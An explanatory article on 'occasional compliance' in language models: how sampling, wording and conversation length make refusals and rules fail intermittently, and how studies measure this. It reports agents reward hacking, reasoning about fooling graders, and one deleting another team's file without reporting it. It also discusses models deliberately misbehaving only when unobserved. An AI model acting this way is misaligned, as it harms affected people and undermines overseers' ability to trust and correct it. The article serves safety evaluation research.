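# Occasional Compliance: Inconsistency Across Turns as an Alignment Problem in Language Models

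## What does it mean for a model to behave inconsistently?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on large collections of writing, then train them further to act as assistants that answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as for help building a bomb. Alignment is the field that tries to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Some alignment failures happen whenever a certain kind of request comes up, while others are irregular. A model can refuse a harmful request ninety-nine times and help on the hundredth, or follow a rule for fourteen messages and break it in the fifteenth. Occasional compliance means that a model behaves correctly in most responses but sometimes does what it normally refuses to do. A model can give two different answers to the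 same question because of the way it produces text.

### How one prompt yields many responses

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the result of each draw.

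A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Suppose a response can start with only two tokens: "Sorry", which opens a refusal, and "Sure", which opens an answer. Suppose also that "Sorry" has a probability of 99% at T = 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 shrinks to about 10 to 1, and "Sure" comes up about 9% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds, and "Sure" comes up about once in ten thousand draws. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, and "Sure" should never appear.

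Even greedy decoding varies in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differ because computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

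To say that a model refuses a request means that it refuses with high probability, because the model generates refusals by the same process as any other text. That probability can be high before the model has written a word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of one model's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests opened with "I'm sorry, but I", and that the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether a greedy response would be a refusal. The paper also took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled each prompt ten times. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%. These figures measure how firmly the refusals held, but they are limited evidence about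 harm, because some of the prompts were harmless and a response can fail to refuse without giving any real help.

### What counts as one failure

Counting failures requires defined units. A response is one output of the model to one input. A turn is one user message together with the model's response to it. A trajectory is a whole conversation, or a whole run of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools). An attempt is one fresh try at getting a behaviour from the model, whether with the same prompt or a varied one. These terms vary between laboratories. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, uses "trial" for one attempt at a task and "transcript" for the full record of it. Twenty turns and twenty attempts both produce twenty responses, but they are different experiments, because the model's input at each turn includes everything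 both sides have written so far, while a new attempt includes nothing from earlier attempts.

Researchers also have to decide which responses are failures, and with tens of thousands of responses, there are too many for people to read. They usually use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request, the response and grading instructions, then returns a label. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used three labels: refusal, partial help with caveats, and compliance. Anthropic says such graders are flexible and capture nuance, but are themselves non-deterministic and need to be checked against human graders.

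If the judge labels responses inconsistently, a model can look inconsistent when it isn't. Larsen had two judge models label the same responses, and they agreed 89% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the tested models, 32% of prompts received more than one label across repeated runs according to one judge, and 27% according to the other. On 154 prompts, another model gave five identical responses. The judge still gave mixed labels on nine of these prompts, so all of the apparent inconsistency there came from the judge.

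Howard and colleagues compared the majority vote of three judge models with their own labels on 50 responses. The vote matched the human majority on 45, about as often as the three human labelers agreed with one another (82% to 90% for each pair). In all five mismatches, the judge models labeled the response a refusal and most of the humans did not, so the panel, if anything, undercounts lapses. Fifty responses is a small sample, though, and the disagreements among the humans suggest that the line between refusing and helping is blurry.

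### Three kinds of inconsistency

A single response cannot be inconsistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) build their case in *Position* on this point. They argue that developers train and grade models one input at a time, while many failures appear only when several responses are compared. They define consistency using two relations. R is a relation between two inputs, such as "these ask the same thing", and S is the relation that should then hold between the two outputs, such as "these give the same answer". The consistency score is 0 if S holds whenever R does, and −1 if R holds and S fails. Different choices of R define different kinds of inconsistency, three of which matter for occasional compliance.

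A model can respond differently to the same prompt on a second try. For example, someone asks an assistant for a passage from a copyrighted book, gets a refusal, presses "retry" and gets the passage. Larsen recorded 20 runs of one prompt, at four temperatures with five seeds each, in which the model refused ten times, partly helped seven times and complied three times. A tester who ran the prompt once could have concluded that the model refuses, partly helps or complies.

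A model can respond differently to the same request when the wording changes. For example, it may give warmer feedback on a short story if the user mentions being proud of it. Pres and colleagues use this tendency to side with the user, known as sycophancy, as their main example because each reply looks sensible until one compares the two. Answers can also change with wording when chance plays no part. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions under deterministic decoding and found that rephrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions.

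Paraphrasing a prompt changes only its wording, while framing also changes how it presents the situation. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses the rate at which paraphrasing alone flips a model's decision as a baseline and measures how much framing adds to it. Describing the situation in value-laden terms added about 21 percentage points on average across the comparisons, while describing it more vividly added roughly nothing. The pattern held across six model families, which suggests that models are sensitive to particular kinds of framing and that testing one kind is a poor guide to the effect of another.

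A model may keep a rule early in a conversation and drop it later. *Drift No More?* (2025) tests how long rules last when a user asks for exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, 100 to 200 words long, and then over the next several messages asks for something slightly more conversational, then for a personal anecdote. The rule that is dropped can also be a safety safeguard, which matters far more than formatting. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards are more dependable in short exchanges. The company gave the example of a user who talks about suicide. ChatGPT may rightly suggest a hotline at the first mention, yet much later in a long exchange it may give a reply that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Ordinary instructions can fade much sooner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues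 that found significant drift from a model's instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

A model with a small, constant chance of breaking a rule at each turn will, in many conversations, follow the rule for a while and then break it. A late failure alone therefore doesn't show that the length of the conversation made the model more likely to break the rule. To show that, a researcher has to compare the chance of failure at early turns with the chance at late ones.

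The three kinds of inconsistency can also occur together. A user who is refused at turn 3 and asks again in softer words at turn 9 has tried a second time, changed the wording and lengthened the conversation. If the model then complies, the transcript alone is not enough to tell which change was responsible.

### The same average, two different patterns

Suppose a company reviews 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and the judge marks 20 of the 2,000 responses as bad. The per-response rate, the share of responses that are failures, is 20 / 2,000, or 1%. The rate would be the same wherever in the conversations the 20 failures occurred.

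| | All 20 failures in one conversation | Each failure in a different conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 20 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
| Per-response rate | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations with a failure | 1 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Trajectory failure rate | 1% | 20% |

The trajectory failure rate is the share of conversations that contain at least one failure. With these totals, it can be any whole percentage from 1% to 20% while the per-response rate stays at 1%.

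The company would need to handle the two columns differently. In the left column, a single user got only bad responses. Something in that conversation presumably triggered them, and an engineer who reads the transcript has a fair chance of finding out what. In the right column, a fifth of all users each got one bad response and nineteen good ones, and an engineer who opens any one of their transcripts may see nothing unusual before the failure. If a single bad response is enough to do harm, for instance by giving dangerous instructions, then twenty users have received a harmful response in the right column, compared with one in the left.

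The same arithmetic applies to 100 harmful prompts with 20 attempts at each, in place of 100 conversations with 20 turns each. The model might always answer one prompt and never the other 99, or it might answer 20 of the prompts once each. A test that tries every prompt once would report 1% on average in both cases, but a user who tries each prompt 20 times would get answers to one prompt in the first case and 20 in the second. This example leaves open how fast the risk grows with more turns and attempts, and which score best describes a whole conversation.

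### When a different answer is the right one

Some variation in a model's responses is desirable. A user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and Howard and colleagues aimed to preserve refusals at high temperature because people value the variety that high temperature brings. This kind of variation changes the wording and content of a response but not whether the model decides to help.

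Sometimes the decision should change as well. A question about how much of a medicine is dangerous means something different after an hour of messages about despair than it does from a parent childproofing a cupboard. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to make the model refuse harmful details, calm the situation or point to support when earlier messages have changed the meaning of a later one. In the company's own tests on long conversations, the training improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A consistency test that put the same question into both conversations and required the same answer would wrongly count this improvement as a defect.

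Pres and colleagues agree that models should not be perfectly consistent. A model may give terse answers to a user who asks for them, or follow values that a user has chosen to state, but in their scheme it should not guess those values from traits such as race or sex. They also note that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in a useless way, by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, as a model that refused everything would.

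The formula depends heavily on R, the relation that defines which inputs are equivalent. Pres and colleagues consider the objection that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must now specify which differences between prompts should matter instead of specifying the right answer. They reply that the new task is easier, since checking whether two responses agree takes less work than writing a correct one. This reply is convincing for paraphrases but weaker for long conversations, where every earlier message is a possible reason to answer differently. The bullet-point test is a small example of the problem. When the user asks for a more conversational tone, a model that loosens its tone has arguably just followed the newer instruction, but if it also writes a fourth bullet point, which nobody asked for, it has broken the rule.

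## Why treat occasional compliance as a separate problem from steady misbehaviour?

Failing in one response out of a hundred is a mild nuisance if the model writes one bullet point too many, but dangerous if it explains how to make a nerve agent. Alignment researchers drew this distinction years before chatbots became popular. It is the oldest reason for separating occasional compliance from consistent misbehaviour, in which a model does the wrong thing in most or all cases of a given kind.

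### When one failure is too many

Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Machine learning usually rewards good average results, which a rare disaster barely changes. Suppose each episode of a system's work earns a reward of up to 1. A safe system earns 0.90 every time, while a riskier one earns 0.91 except in one episode in 10,000, which ends in catastrophe and earns −1. Training for average reward would favour the riskier system, which still averages about 0.9098.

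Christiano therefore scores a system on both the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs. The reward score is needed because a system could avoid every catastrophe by being useless. During training, a reviewer reads the record of an episode and should mark it catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle. Once deployed, the system cannot consult the reviewer, and a single catastrophe counts as outright failure.

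This scheme assumes that a system can behave in a way that never leads to catastrophe, whatever situation it faces. A commenter on the post called this a strong assumption, since a reviewer who judged only outcomes could always find a situation in which the system was doomed. The objection has less force for chatbots, because giving harmful instructions is the model's own act and it can always refuse. The commenter also doubted that preventing catastrophes needed special effort, arguing that even a fairly weak system that accepted human correction would know enough to avoid them. Occasional compliance is a reason to doubt this, because a model that usually refuses a request can evidently recognise it but still sometimes complies.

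Christiano's later post *Low stakes alignment* sets catastrophes aside and considers cases where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour counts. He used these cases to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making a model pursue it robustly. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing alignment this way and described one half as the difficulty of telling whether an action was good at all. Occasional compliance mostly belongs to the other half, because people can usually see easily that a bomb recipe is a failure.

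*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that merging the two halves, by attaching a large penalty to catastrophes and training on the average as before, gives only a weak guarantee. The guarantee covers average behaviour and holds only while the inputs in use resemble those in training. Users of a public chatbot will keep sending it things its developers never thought of. Christiano started with the idea of searching for situations in which the system fails and training on them. This would work with unlimited search, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so adversarial training can only approximate it.

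### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Christiano sorted failures by their cost. It is also possible to sort them by how repeatable they are, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, in ways that serve no goal. Their method is to run one model many times on the same task. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. Then

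error = bias² + variance

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over all the tasks:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

At 0, the model makes the same mistake on every run, and at 1, its average result is right and all of its error comes from variation between runs.

The 100 harmful prompts from the previous section, each tried 20 times, illustrate the split between bias and variance. A response scores 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses, so the correct score is always 0. If the model complies in a share p of its attempts at a prompt, its average score is p. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p.

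| | One prompt answered in all 20 attempts | Twenty prompts answered in 1 of 20 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate p on those prompts | 1 | 0.05 |
| Squared bias, summed | 1 × 1² = 1 | 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 |
| Variance, summed | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Total error | 1 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.95 |

Both models comply in 20 of 2,000 attempts and have the same total error, but error-incoherence separates them almost completely. Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error form for coding tasks, where each unit test (a small automatic check of the code) passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions they used a version based on the probability a model gives each option, and two other versions gave similar results.

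### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally drew at least 30 samples per question.

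Error-incoherence had its clearest link to reasoning length, rising in every setting when the researchers sorted questions by how much reasoning the model produced on average. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained the trend. To test this, the researchers split samples of the same question at the median length. The longer samples were substantially more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, since a run that goes wrong early may become both longer and more erratic.

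Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow the many steps needed to reach it.

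A model's random error can fall even as variance makes up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08. Its random error has fallen by more than half, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%. The paper makes clear that the measure is relative, but "more incoherent" is easy to misread as "less reliable".

The paper's forecast is less well supported than its measurements. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But a wrong answer to a physics question reveals little about a model's goals, and nearly all of the tasks have a known right answer that training also rewarded. The researchers acknowledge the second limit, writing that bias could come to dominate if developers train for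 a badly specified objective, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. The models are also from 2025, well behind today's. The measurements do support a narrower finding, that repeated runs of these models on the same task diverged more when the runs were long. One clean run of an agent on a long task is therefore weak evidence about how the next run will go.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

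Current models range from failing rarely to failing routinely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked or takes a forbidden shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

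Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These averages limit how each model's cheating could have been spread across scenarios. Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that its scenario rates add up to 20 percentage points. It therefore cannot have cheated in more than about a fifth of the runs of any scenario, so its cheating was occasional wherever it occurred. Fable's rates add up to about 103 points, so it might have cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never elsewhere, or in about one run in 25 of every scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in most runs of at least one scenario,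 and probably of many.

The low scores are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of not cheating in any of five runs.

### Different tests and different repairs

A tester can find consistent misbehaviour by trying many different tasks once each, because almost any attempt at a task that triggers the misbehaviour will reveal it. Finding occasional compliance also requires repeating each task, so studies of it sample the same prompt many times.

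The remedies can differ even more. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions over groups of up to 32 samples, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Majority voting likewise reduces occasional failures but not consistent ones. If a model fails 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of three attempts fails only 0.7% of the time, but if it fails 95% of the time, the majority fails 99.3% of the time. Consistent misbehaviour needs a change to whatever produces it, such as the training objective. Voting is also little help after an agent has acted, because an action such as deleting a file usually cannot be undone.

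Some fixes, such as closing a loophole, work against both steady and occasional misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. But this approach only works for loopholes that somebody has noticed.

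### Is the difference only one of degree?

For a single prompt, occasional compliance is just misbehaviour at a low rate. The compliance rate p can be anything from 0 to 1, error-incoherence for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 − p, and there is no natural point where occasional compliance becomes steady misbehaviour. The models on Gray Swan's list are similarly spread across the range.

The objection is much weaker across many prompts. The two models in the table above have the same overall rate, so a lower rate can't explain how they differ. Even for one prompt, the size of p changes what a developer should do. A single test nearly always catches a failure that occurs 95% of the time but nearly always misses one that occurs 1% of the time. Majority voting reduces failures when p is below one half and increases them when p is above it.

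A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Britain's AI Security Institute found models cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations and warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A rate that is tolerable today may therefore become intolerable without changing. Christiano's argument depends on how much damage one failure can do, and doesn't require a sharp boundary between rare and common failures.

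### Failures that only look random

A failure may also look random because nobody has found its trigger. Suppose a model complies whenever a message contains a date in a certain format, and 5% of messages do. A tester who ignores dates will record a 5% failure rate and an error-incoherence of 0.95, but sorting the messages by date format would show that the model always fails on one group and never on the other. The Hot Mess experiments could have this problem. On GPQA and MMLU, each sample had a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so any consistent effect of particular examples was counted as variance.

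Real triggers can have large effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If one agent in ten had such a neighbour, the overall rate would be 6.2%, which is far from the rate in either group. Difficulty can also trigger cheating. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach.

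To check whether a failure came from the input or from chance in sampling, a tester can run the same input many times. If the model fails nearly every time, something in the input is responsible. If it fails only now and then, chance plays a real part. Howard and colleagues' repeated sampling of refused prompts suggests that chance often does play a part. Most cases probably involve both. Knowing that an agent has a cheating neighbour raises its estimated risk of cheating to 44%, but whether that agent will cheat remains uncertain.

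### Misbehaving rarely on purpose

A rare failure may be deliberate. A model with a goal of its own could behave well whenever it might be caught and misbehave only when the opportunity was worth it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains how such a goal could arise even if training rewards acceptable behaviour, because the model may learn an objective that differs systematically from the one it was trained on. Over many runs, this model would have a low failure rate and high error-incoherence, just like a model that sometimes fails by accident. The formula for error-incoherence uses only outcomes, so we can't use it to tell whether failures were deliberate.

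Some cheating is deliberate in the sense that the model writes out its reasons first. In Thaman's tests, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents reason openly about fooling the grader, and sometimes mention an instruction against cheating while ignoring it. Britain's AISI had a judge model check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the judge may miss cases. The Decoder describes records in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions.

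These records are good evidence that not all cheating is random, but they do not show that the models chose when to cheat. A model may think of cheating only by chance and then produce a coherent argument for it. A model that timed its lapses would fail more often when it believed nobody was watching, or when more was at stake. Researchers have to compare failure rates in those conditions with rates in ordinary ones, because an overall rate would hide the difference. The answer also affects the choice of repair. A majority vote over three attempts will usually correct a chance failure, but if the model has chosen when to fail, all three attempts may fail together.

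## How often does a model change its answer to the same request?

The most direct way to measure occasional compliance is to send a model the same request many times and count how often its decision changes. Safety benchmarks typically use each prompt only one to three times, which is too few to measure this well.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen took 876 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection that covers violence, hate speech, crime and similar topics, and sent them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, which produced 70,080 responses in all. Larsen summarises the 20 labels for a prompt in a Safety Stability Index (SSI):

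SSI = runs with the most common label / all runs.

A prompt that the model refuses in all 20 runs has an SSI of 1. The prompt described earlier, with ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliances, has an SSI of 10/20, or 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in the 20 runs.

| Model | Responses that refused | Flip rate | Unstable prompts | Mean SSI |
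|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 |

The flip rates in the table count changes from refusal to partial help as well as from refusal to full compliance, although the paper's abstract describes a flip as a model refusing in some runs and complying in others. The share of prompts that drew both a refusal and full compliance is therefore probably lower than these rates.

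A high SSI doesn't mean a model is safe. Gemma changed its decisions least but also refused least often. A prompt that a model answers every time gets a perfect 1. A prompt that it refuses 16 times and answers 4 times gets 0.8, which is just enough to count as stable even though the model sometimes complies.

Lowering the temperature made decisions more consistent, but not necessarily safer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with a flip among the five seeds rose from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1. The flips at temperature 0 may come from rounding differences on the hardware. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that responses at higher temperatures were often too incoherent to be useful.

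The least stable prompts mostly asked for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or passages from books. Prompts with obvious danger words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than average, and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable. These correlations are weak (0.18 and −0.21), and a statistical model that used several such features distinguished unstable prompts from stable ones only moderately well. This is mildly reassuring, since inconsistent answers to requests for song lyrics are less alarming than inconsistent answers about explosives. However, Larsen also gives an example of a request for harmful instructions that the model refused only 3 times in 20, partly answered 9 times and fully answered 8 times.

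### How well one run predicts twenty

Larsen also simulated smaller tests by drawing a few of the 20 responses to each prompt at random and comparing their majority label with the majority of all 20. A single response matched 92.4% of the time, three responses 95.0% and ten responses 97.8%. The average match rate for single responses is the same as the average SSI, because if 17 of 20 runs refused, a response drawn at random has a 17 in 20 chance of matching the majority.

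On this basis Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more before a decision to deploy a model. That is sensible for learning what a model usually does, but much less useful for finding lapses. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 85% of the time and complies 15% of the time. The majority label is a refusal, and a bigger sample will only confirm it. Three samples would contain no compliance 61% of the time, and ten samples 20% of the time. A tester looking for occasional compliance should report how many samples complied instead of taking a majority.

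### Similar scores, different failure rates

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from electronics, where engineers heat, shake or overload parts to make weak ones fail sooner. For a language model, the stress is a higher temperature or a slightly altered prompt, combined with many repetitions. Broadwater treats each response as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes, like the toss of a weighted coin. For a given model, prompt and temperature, the estimated chance of failure is

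p̂ = failures / runs,

and the expected number of failures in Q similar queries is Q × p̂.

The experiment used four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) and 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by running each prompt three times at temperature 0. GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978, so they looked about equally safe. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at the same temperature, and GPT-OSS failed in 7.8% of responses and Gemma in 19.5%.

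Repetition alone can't explain why the two models separated. Three runs per prompt should give a noisier average than 100 runs, but not a systematically higher one. The benchmark awards 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for a response that merely lacks an explicit refusal, and 0 for any other failure. Scoring the labels from the 100-run test this way gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance is a poor explanation for gaps that large in 270 responses per model, so the two tests probably differed in more than the number of runs.

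Repetition helps to find prompts that fail only some of the time. A prompt with a 2% failure rate will show no failures in 94% of three-run tests, but in only 13% of 100-run tests. In line with this, all four models had a smaller share of failure-free prompts in the longer test.

The comparison between the two models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
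|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. Most of Gemma's were responses without an explicit refusal, a category that under the judge's instructions included even safe, academic discussions of harmful requests. Gemma's rate of harmful content was roughly a quarter of its headline failure rate.

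Broadwater converts the rates into expected incidents, about 19,500 for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS in every 100,000 queries. These numbers hold only if the queries resemble the test prompts, and most chatbot users don't ask for help with fraud or weapons. The average also combines occasional compliance with consistent misbehaviour. At temperature 0, repeated responses to a prompt are often nearly identical, so a rate of 19.5% could come largely from 17 or 18 of the 90 prompts failing every time. A tester needs each prompt's failure rate to tell the two apart.

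Raising the temperature did not reliably make models fail more often. In a preliminary test on Gemma alone, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference to three of the models, and GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and calculated that 50 runs of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three runs.

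### Prompts that look safe under greedy decoding

Many benchmarks test models only with greedy decoding. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that this can hide most of a model's risk. They sort attack prompts into three groups. A prompt is robustly safe if the greedy response and several random samples are all harmless. It is a deterministic failure if the greedy response is already harmful. It is a concealed risk if the greedy response is harmless but at least one sample is harmful. In one of their examples, the greedy response was safe, but 3 of 16 responses were harmful.

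Their "illusion index" is the share of the risk under sampling that greedy decoding misses:

illusion index = (sampled rate − greedy rate) / sampled rate.

The greedy rate is the share of prompts with a harmful greedy response, and the sampled rate is the share with at least one harmful response in eight samples. The paper reports rates of 6% and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, which give an index of 0.81. For Phi-2, a small and weakly protected model, the rates are 60% and 75%, and the index is 0.20. According to the paper's caption, the overall pattern comes from simulations, so these figures are better read as an illustration of the argument than as measurements. Howard and colleagues' real samples of refused prompts, described earlier, support the basic point on a smaller scale.

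Joshi and colleagues' figures show that greedy decoding is a worse guide to the remaining risk in more capable models. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that such models hide more of their risk. From Mistral 7B to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the index rises from 0.45 to 0.89 because the visible part of the risk shrinks from 30% to 3%, while the concealed part stays at about 25 percentage points. The total falls from 55% to 28%, so the models with the highest index are also the safest under sampling.

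A company would not fully remove the concealed risk by using greedy decoding in its product too. This would suppress harmful responses that appear only under sampling, but it would also make responses less varied. Any prompt that still got through would work reliably, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and rewording a prompt can change the greedy response.

### Suicide questions asked 100 times each

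These experiments mostly used small models that anyone can download. In October 2024, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his colleagues tested models behind three of the best-known chatbots. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each model 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total, as 404 Media reports in *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated how risky the questions were, according to a Harvard Gazette interview, *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The questions ranged from very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, to very high risk, such as how to make sure that an attempt succeeds.

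The researchers recorded whether each response answered the question directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and none of the three chatbots ever gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk one. That is a good result, but a chatbot could have a small failure rate that doesn't show up in 100 runs. A model that directly answered a question 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs.

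Between those extremes, ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time. These averages don't show that ChatGPT changed its answer to any one question, although Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, describes such results as inconsistent. There were only five high-risk questions, and a model that always answered four of them and never answered the fifth would score 80%. The averages do show that ChatGPT's decisions didn't follow the clinicians' ranking. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found a similar pattern in four studies, where chatbots roughly matched clinical judgement at the extremes of risk but not in the middle.

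In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again with 100 runs per question but with a judge model to label the responses. GPT-5 answered high-risk questions directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, so newer versions did not steadily become more cautious.

Inconsistency is much clearer in the six very-high-risk questions, because the paper reports enough detail to reconstruct the counts. GPT-5 gave no direct answers in 600 responses. GPT-5.1 gave 82, but 81 were to a single question, which it evidently treated as acceptable. GPT-5.2 gave one. A tester who asked each question once would have had an 81% chance of catching GPT-5.1's main failure and a 1% chance of catching GPT-5.2's only failure.

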